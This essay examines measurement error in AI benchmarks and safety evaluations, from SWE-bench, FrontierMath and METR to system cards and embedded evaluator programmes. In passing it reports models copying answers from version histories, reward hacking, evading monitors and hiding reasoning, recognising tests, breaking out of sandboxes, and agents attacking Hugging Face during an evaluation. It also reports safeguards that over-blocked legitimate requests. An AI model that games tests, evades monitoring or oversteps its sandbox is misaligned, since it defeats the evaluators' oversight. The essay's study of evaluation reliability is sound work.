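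OpenAI published examples of this but no rate, so the size of the error is unknown. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's surprising passes came from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score. The strict tests lowered the score, and neither error was visible in the total. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark 18 months after releasing it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### The replacement lasts five months

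OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. It had tested Pro for contamination and found much less than in Verified, but OpenAI didn't mention any audit of the tasks themselves in its recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit and withdrew its recommendation.

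An automatic filter read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents that could access the code and run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

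Both counts leave out any faults among the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag. If a tenth of those were broken, the total would rise by 6 percentage points. The counts could also be too high, because people who review only suspicious tasks may come to expect a fault in every one. "Not broken" was not the most common verdict on any of the 286 flagged tasks, which could mean the filter was very accurate or the engineers were easily persuaded. Mixing in 50 unflagged tasks without telling the engineers would have tested both possibilities.

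The best score, 80.3%, is also strangely high. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every honest solution, no honest model could have scored above 70%. The top model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these are easier than intended because their tests accept incomplete repairs. A model can also pass by guessing or remembering a hidden requirement.

A model can also look up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that in 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the version history or the web. When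 Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The 63% amounts to about 55 points of the original score, but the model lost only 14 points when it had to work without the answers. It could therefore do most of those tasks by itself. Counting every retrieved repair as a failure would have given a score of 32%, which is further from 73% than the uncorrected 87%.

### FrontierMath's error rate goes from 7% to 42%

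In FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large integer, and a script compares the answer with an answer key. Guessing almost never works, but the problem statement, the key or the script can still contain errors.

When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI, which runs it, estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) puts known, uncorrected errors at 2% and uses 10% in its calculations to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 135 of the 350 problems were corrected and 12 were removed, which together make up 42%. Tier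 4, the hardest group, shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Epoch AI had previously fixed errors as it found them. The changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records repairs to two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grading script, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Epoch also found that several models had correctly answered a public problem as written, though its author had meant to ask something different. Repairs like these were sensible, but Epoch could not tell from them how many errors remained.

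The low estimate of the error rate also affected a conclusion about what the models could solve. In October 2025 Epoch pooled 127 runs by various models on the private problems in Tiers 1–3. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, and Epoch estimated that more runs would not raise this above 70%. Allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were too hard for the models. The corrected version later addressed errors in 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, so only 57% had been sound. The models had probably solved a few of the faulty problems, so the solved problems and the sound ones won't be exactly the same set. But many of the problems that looked too hard for the models may have been impossible for anyone to solve because of their errors.

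Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrected version of FrontierMath raised scores across the board and barely changed the rankings. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Part of the increase must come from the repairs, though the newsletter presents it as a significant increase in mathematical ability. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% and 38% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If that model got no credit for any faulty problem, it had solved about 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1–3 and 61% of those in Tier 4. The repairs could therefore explain the whole gap between the two models on Tiers 1–3 and a little under half of it on Tier 4. Scores for the same model on both versions would show how much of the gap the repairs do explain.

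Unlike a fully public benchmark, FrontierMath can be checked for contamination by comparing a model's scores on shared and private problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds back the rest. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the shared problems in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the private ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the private ones, the opposite of what contamination would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with only 48 private problems in Tier 4, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

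The corrected Tier 4 was useful for about three months. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by 12 September GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI system, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The AI solutions to the tier's problems are also the best available check on the correction. Guessing almost never works, so a match between a model's answer and the key is good evidence that the key is right. The evidence is weaker for any problem where the reviewers relied on a similar model to work out the new answer.

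### One curve and a few long tasks

METR's time horizon starts from how long each task takes a skilled person. METR runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the human time rises:

log-odds of success = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time t doubles. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

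Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 13 of 20 four-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 12 hours. If the model had passed one more four-hour task, the curve would reach 50% at about 35 hours. Longer tasks make the estimate steadier, but they are expensive to produce and METR has few of them.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. In March, it corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates for Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours. In May, METR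 warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating has had a larger effect than any of this. GPT-5.4's horizon was about 13 hours when METR counted passes obtained by reward hacking, and about 6 hours when it didn't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's figure was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gives the lowest possible value, and counting them as passes gives the highest. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

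In the January figures, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, each change is equivalent to a certain amount of progress:

| Change | Effect on the horizon | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| New task suite (GPT-5) | 2.3 to 3.6 hours | 2 months |
| Modelling correction | up to 20% lower | up to 1 month |
| Removing reward hacking (GPT-5.4) | 13 to 6 hours | 3 months |
| Scoring of cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11 to over 270 hours | over 13 months |

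METR reports a confidence interval with its estimates, and the one for Opus 4.6 was wide enough to show that the modelling and the choice of tasks mattered. But an interval calculated under one rule for cheating doesn't include how the estimate would change under the other rules. Averaging the three estimates wouldn't help, because they measure different things, and none of them measures how the model performs with the shortcuts removed.

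### Reading the failures and not the passes

The corrections to SWE-bench in 2024 and to FrontierMath raised scores, while METR's treatment of reward hacking and Cursor's study lowered them. Whether scores rise or fall depends largely on which results the auditors examine. An audit that starts from failures tends to raise scores, whereas METR and Cursor examined how models had obtained their passes.

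OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench focused more on tests that reject valid solutions than on tests that accept wrong ones. In 2024, reviewers rated how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, but could report tests that were too easy to satisfy only in a free-text field. The 2026 audit of Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it missed any task whose tests were so weak that o3 always passed. The audit of SWE-bench Pro did include weak tests as a category, and its two reviews differed most on that category. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

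OpenAI could also have audited a random sample of the 362 tasks in Verified that o3 solved consistently. Reviewing 50 of them would have added only about a third to the number of tasks the engineers reviewed. If none of the 50 had weak tests, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of the 362 did.

Auditors also tend to start late, when scores approach the ceiling, partly because faults are easier to find then. When GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, it failed 334 tasks, and the 82 faulty tasks could make up at most a quarter of these. A model that scores 80.9% fails only about 95 tasks, and up to 86% of those could be faulty, so someone reading its failures at random could find mostly faulty tasks. OpenAI's agents and Epoch's AI-assisted review suggest that better models also make better reviewers.

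Errors in a benchmark do damage long before models saturate it. OpenAI used SWE-bench to track whether its models were approaching a risk threshold for autonomy, but GPT-4o scored half as much on the original version as on the checked tasks. Developers did that checking when the best agents scored 20%, so a benchmark can be audited before it is saturated.

### How much did measurement contribute?

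Most of these repairs needed no reliability statistics. People and models found the faults by reading individual items. Repeated runs would not have exposed the overly strict tests, and closing off the version history didn't require a variance estimate. The rankings on FrontierMath hardly changed when Epoch corrected 42% of the problems, which suggests that a reliability coefficient for ranking would have been high before the corrections.

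OpenAI did use repeated runs to choose which tasks to read, identifying the 138 tasks from 64 runs of o3. Only METR's modelling correction was fully a statistical repair, because METR's statistical model is part of how it measures.

The error rates are better evidence for measuring first. Epoch had assumed rates of 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified and 7% to 10% for FrontierMath, and audits later found at least 16% and 42%. A small random sample could have exposed the FrontierMath mistake. With 42% of the problems faulty, a careful review of 30 would find about 13 faulty ones on average, and the chance of finding three or fewer is below 1 in 5,000. The reviewers would have to catch the faults, though. Three developers read every task in SWE-bench Verified and still let through at least 82 faulty ones.

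A benchmark's error rate also doesn't determine whether to repair or replace it. Epoch repaired FrontierMath, whereas OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, which had a somewhat lower estimated error rate, and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. Evaluators can correct an answer key, but they can't undo a model's training on a published fix.

Epoch's next mathematics benchmark has no answer key, so it avoids the problem of wrong reference answers. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The best of five systems, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean. A mistake there could turn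 an open problem into an easy one, and an audit of the failures would not find it.

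## What hinders these checks at frontier developers?

The company that built a model is in the best position to measure an evaluation's error. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the result for every item and can rerun their own models whenever they like, and Anthropic published Miller's guide to error bars. Yet outsiders learn much more about the error of some safety results than of others.

### What recent system cards report

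A system card is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. The table draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and on two published accounts of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The accounts are Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi.

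| Evaluation | Result | Reported about size or error |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2: finding known software vulnerabilities | 89.6%, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 | 1,829 vulnerabilities |
| Mythos 5.2: reaching outside a weakened sandbox | 3.1%, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1 | Over 1,800 scenarios |
| Mythos 5.2: helping experts in two scenarios from the biology tests | 13 and 14 participants said the task was impossible in 16 hours without the model | 16 participants per scenario |
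| Astra: fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past a model's refusals) | Higher refusal rates than two earlier models | 95% intervals; half the prompts from an attacker not used in training |
| Astra: jailbreaks over several turns | Better than earlier models | The model must withstand all of n attempts |
| Astra: malicious instructions hidden in outside content | 99.79%, up from 96.23% | Average over attacks |
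| Astra: simulation of internal coding tasks | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 54,000 tasks |

Where a developer gives the number of items, readers can calculate a rough interval. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the standard error of the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in the sandbox test is about 0.6 points. The 0.2-point gap is therefore no evidence that either model behaves better, while the drop from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance. For the 13 of 16 participants, Wilson's method gives an interval from 57% to 93%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the participants seem to have worked in teams.

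The uncertainty intervals on OpenAI's jailbreak test don't account for its main flaw, which is that attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that those earlier models were therefore bound to do worse. A new model with just as many weaknesses in different places would also look more robust, because the attackers hadn't searched for its weaknesses. Holding back one attacker from training doesn't solve this problem. The multi-turn test is fairer because its attackers adjust to whichever model they face.

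The halved number of flags depends on how well the monitor detects each model's misbehaviour. If it detected 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags for the same behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so some of the improvement is probably real, but OpenAI would need the monitor's detection rate for each model to say how much.

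The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the LLM judges in that card mostly came from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It says this shows that some verdicts are too confident, not that the model is unsafe.

Developers do write about elicitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation, and another on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers against that requirement. One practice it records is reporting pass@5, which counts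 an item as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. A developer that reports pass@5 already has the results of five attempts, so it could publish their average and spread without running anything more.

Developers sometimes fail to elicit a model's abilities well in a test, and they may have no other test to use. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic judged that it had under-elicited the model in a test of whether it could time rare harmful actions well. This made Anthropic less confident in the result, and it had no alternative test.

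### Settings missing from the public record

The gaps extend well beyond system cards. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) gathered 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

That criterion is strict. If a rerun needed five settings and each was independently recorded half the time, about 97% of the combinations would fail. But a comparison within the study suggests that developers record much less than half. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. The study uses structured records, so it may miss settings that a developer mentions only in the text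 of a long document.

In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. A fault in that party's harness or grader would go unnoticed, since there is no second result to compare. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some may have used different set-ups on purpose, so this isn't an error rate. Still, a reader who sees one published score should expect another laboratory's score to differ noticeably.

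Benchmark builders report little more about measurement error than developers do. Messing surveyed 13 benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompt wording or temperature. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to instructions, gave uncertainty intervals that accounted only for the choice of items.

### The price of ten repetitions

Epoch's new benchmark of 68 open conjectures allows each system $300 per problem. A run that uses the whole budget costs $20,400, so ten runs cost $204,000, and ten runs of all five systems Epoch tested would cost just over $1 million. An academic group could hardly pay that for one benchmark. A frontier developer could, but it runs dozens of evaluations on each model, often on several versions.

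Measuring an error takes fewer runs than reducing it by averaging. Two runs of every item give an estimate of how much luck contributes to the score, and would cost $40,800 for one system at Epoch's prices. The estimate is more reliable when a model passes a reasonable share of the items. The best system on Epoch's benchmark scored only 3%, or two conjectures, so two runs would give a poor estimate there.

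Measuring how often an LLM judge contradicts itself can cost almost nothing, so price is a poor excuse for skipping it. Messing's 50,760 verdicts on AILuminate, a benchmark of hazardous requests, cost about $12 in total. The transcript of a long agent run costs much more to grade than those short replies, but usually less than it cost to produce.

The main expense in these checks is people's time. METR has 31 tasks that take a skilled person more than eight hours each, so having one person do every task takes at least 248 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that costs about $25,000. Using three people per task, enough for a rough idea of how much people differ, would cost about $75,000. Anthropic's two expert scenarios involved 32 participants. If each used the full 16 hours, the study took 512 hours of specialists' time, and ten repetitions would take 5,120 hours. The small number of suitable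 specialists may limit such repetitions more than money does.

### Two weeks between models

Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and a *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At OpenAI, 75 days separated the Astra card from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Google moved faster still, announcing Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after making Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

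A month-long study of an evaluation's error could therefore describe a model that its developer has already replaced. The study's findings about the judge and the items would stay useful only while the developer kept both. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its graders, data sets and policies change over time, and that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

The model also changes while the tests are running. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so the test erred toward caution by overstating the released model's ability. Further training could just as well make the released model more capable than the tested one, and only repeating the most important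 tests on the final version would show this.

Some mistakes are found after a model's release. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after publishing the model's card, because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. The same day, it added Astra's results on updated versions of its alignment tests, so readers have the model's scores on both the old and new versions.

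Other corrections are smaller than the measurement error. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changed a score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, from 70.7% to 70.6%. Fixing the typo was right, but a test would need about 200,000 independent questions to have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

Saturation leaves even less time for these checks. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection (the hidden instructions in the table) because recent models had saturated them. The score on their replacement is now 99.79%, which leaves 21 failures in 10,000. A grader that wrongly failed one good answer in 500 could produce nearly all of those failures. Anyone who wants to know whether the next model does better has to check the grader first, and by then the test may also need replacing.

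### No answer key for a catastrophe

The company can find out whether its LLM judge is right by running the patch. A developer can't check in a similar way whether its model would help someone build a new biological weapon, because no such attack has happened to compare its test results with, and it can't stage one. It has to rely on proxies, which are things it can measure that probably track the danger.

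Anthropic's expert scenarios are proxies of this kind. One concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Checking this estimate directly for a single submission would mean paying a specialist to work for three weeks without the model. Anthropic instead had the graders' estimate and the participants' opinion, but nobody in either group had tried doing the work without the model.

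The two proxies both indicate that the model saved a lot of time. A third points the other way, since no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its threshold for help with novel weapons. thezvi accepts that decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell which result would have changed it. Without a stated cut-off, readers can't compare the error with the distance to the threshold, even if Anthropic has measured the error well.

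The same difficulty arises with the speed of AI research. Measuring how much a model accelerates Anthropic's work requires knowing how fast the work would go without it. The Opus 5.5 card states that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace. METR later estimated the acceleration inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as 3, though for a different internal model. That range can't settle whether the true value is above 2. thezvi thinks it rules out Anthropic's confidence that Mythos 5.2 is on the safe side of 2, which seems fair as a criticism of the confidence.

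Developers may not even agree on the proxy for harms that nobody has studied much. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls both its threshold for harmful manipulation and its assessment "exploratory".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several kinds of indirect evidence. It argues that severe misalignment which Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely, and supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Combining such different sources is sensible, for the same reason that agreement between air and mercury thermometers was reassuring. It helps less if one error affects several of them. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that could distort both the tests of the current models and the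 experience with earlier ones. (It also contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is hardly an independent check.)

The error from models recognising tests seems to be growing. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The fall from 21% to 3.1% in Anthropic's sandbox test may therefore reflect both better behaviour and better recognition of the test.

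Developers can create part of the missing reference themselves. If OpenAI instructs a model to commit sabotage and hide it, it knows what happened and can count how often the monitor notices. OpenAI learned from such tests that Astra can sometimes escape detection. However, the count covers only sabotage that the model was told to commit, and a model acting on its own might hide its sabotage better or not hide it at all.

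### The best of 27

Hindustan Times put Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of an index of nine benchmarks with a score of 59, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57. If Google had reported 59 ± 2, it would have had no clear lead to announce. Publishing an interval helps readers avoid a false conclusion, but it weakens the top developer's claim to the lead, and its competitors may not publish one.

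A very small change in the data can change which model ranks first. Messing cites an analysis of Chatbot Arena in which removing fewer than ten of about 60,000 votes was enough.

A developer can also use the noise to inflate its score. Messing cites the best-known case, from *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh and colleagues (2025). Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best variant's score. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will be about 2.0 standard errors above the true value on average, compared with 1.5 for ten variants. Messing puts the increase from ten to 27 at roughly 40%, but it is closer to 30%. If the variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, Meta would have gained about 10 points without improving the model.

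Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, and trying many versions and releasing the best one is ordinary product development. But luck inflates the published score if it includes the votes used to pick the winner. If the site discards those votes and scores the winner on new ones, the score reflects only the winner's real advantage. The same remedy works for the engineer who tries 20 prompts.

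New votes would not remove the other advantages that Singh and colleagues describe. Developers could withdraw unfavourable results, and proprietary models received 61.4% of the data from all the contests. Access to the site's data raised performance on similar questions by up to 112%, without matching gains on other benchmarks. This last effect is systematic, so the score would still overstate general ability after any number of votes.

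A developer can also select comparisons that favor its model. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi accuses Google of comparing Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on which made Argon look better, most clearly in the results on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He also often couldn't tell what the scores in the 217-page report meant. This is one critic's reading, but a developer can easily avoid the suspicion by naming the comparison models before it runs the tests.

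Developers have an incentive to score low on tests for dangerous capabilities, because a high score can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. They therefore have less reason to look for a better prompt after a low score than they would on a coding benchmark. Staff can bias the results without cheating, by investigating unwelcome scores and accepting convenient ones.

### Reasons to look anyway

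Developers do publish findings that hurt them. OpenAI audited and then abandoned two coding benchmarks that it had recommended. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it trained the model on the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, although it had written in an earlier version that it used only the public training set. It replaced the public test scores with scores from puzzles that it had not used for training.

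OpenAI also classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model at the High level for AI self-improvement. Both decisions brought extra safeguards, so developers don't always follow the incentive to find low scores. These cases can't show how often they do follow it, because changelogs don't record errors that a developer chose not to look for.

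A faulty test environment can be dangerous in itself. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and evaluations. It later paused any work on Astra-based models that did not meet its strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities first. These measures were meant to contain the model, and more accurate scores would at most be a side effect. But OpenAI was willing to stop work because of how it ran its tests, which makes it harder to argue that competition never leaves developers time to fix their evaluations.

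Developers also have a commercial reason to measure error. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it temporarily gave its cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguards block, leaving customers without an answer. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If so, Fable 5.1 was blocking many legitimate requests, and better estimates of both false positives and missed jailbreaks would have let Anthropic narrow the margin sooner.

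## What hinders these checks at independent bodies?

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for much of what they need to estimate an evaluation's error, though they have no model to sell and so aren't tempted to test 27 variants and publish the best one.

The engineer at the software company is in this position too, because her company rents its coding agent from a developer. She has every patch and every verdict, and she can repeat runs for as long as her budget lasts. But the developer may change the model between her first run and her fifth, and she would mistake the resulting difference for chance. She may see only a summary of the agent's reasoning, and she doesn't know whether the developer's own staff get better results from another harness.

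A public body that tests for dangerous capabilities needs the same things, and its decision is more important. The model version has to stay fixed for all the runs the estimate needs, and the evaluator needs the result for every item, the full transcripts and the developer's best harness. With only total scores, it can't pair two models' results item by item, and without the model's reasoning, it will often miss that the model suspects it is being tested.

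### What developers have provided

OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. It also gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. The choice of harness matters because GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during long runs. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model on every run.

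If an outside body borrows the developer's harness and the harness contains a fault, both of their scores will be wrong, and their agreement will look like confirmation. UK AISI was more independent when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards. Its experts used Codex to build their own harness, which carried a jailbreak from one turn to the next, and the jailbreak worked across the malicious cyber queries that OpenAI had supplied. But because OpenAI chose the queries, the test could have missed a weakness that only other queries would expose.

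Timing also limits the checks. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo objects mainly because some dangers arise earlier, as the attack on Hugging Face did. A late start also leaves little time to measure error. A computer can repeat a test overnight, but finding several specialists to grade the same answers independently may take weeks.

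Earlier access gives evaluators more time, but the model they test may differ from the one the public gets, as when METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Evaluators could do the slow work, such as checking the items and the judge, on an early version and then repeat a small part of the test on the final one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". The details are in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations. These are the arrangements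 for which some terms are public:

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people; Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months; two public reports |
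| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a meta-evaluation, a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Six weeks is enough time to read a random sample of test items and have people regrade a few hundred responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, but it is probably too little to find out how the tests perform on the next model.

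METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. However thoroughly METR examines that run, it can't measure how much misbehaviour varies between runs, so its findings will describe the next run less accurately than this one.

Apollo will get more access than outside testers usually do. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, data sets, the results of training runs with the available reasoning traces, and the ability to query intermediate versions of models. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Apollo will have six people for four months to assess four claims, or about six person-months per claim.

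### Talking to the staff

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answers that there are no standards for such work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

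Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He quotes Apollo's publication rules, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

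This rule hinders the measurement of error less than it might seem to. If an employee mentions that a judge keeps rejecting good answers, Apollo can regrade a sample and publish the result without quoting anyone, provided it has the answers. The restriction on whom Apollo can talk to is worse. The people who know that a harness crashed, or that someone changed a pass mark without announcing it, may not be on the list of approved contacts, so Apollo may never learn that there is a problem to check.

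Employees may also choose to keep quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, evaluators will probably hear less from its staff for a while.

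### Confidential evidence and public numbers

Developers have sound reasons for keeping some evidence private. Anthropic says that some of the information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that details of its training and computing resources are commercially sensitive. METR's team can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models either. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. (It does expect to share the architecture, after internal approval, where an assessment really depends on it.)

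The evaluators worry that the public will have to take their conclusions on trust. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR's embedded team at Anthropic can't easily ask colleagues to repeat an analysis, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

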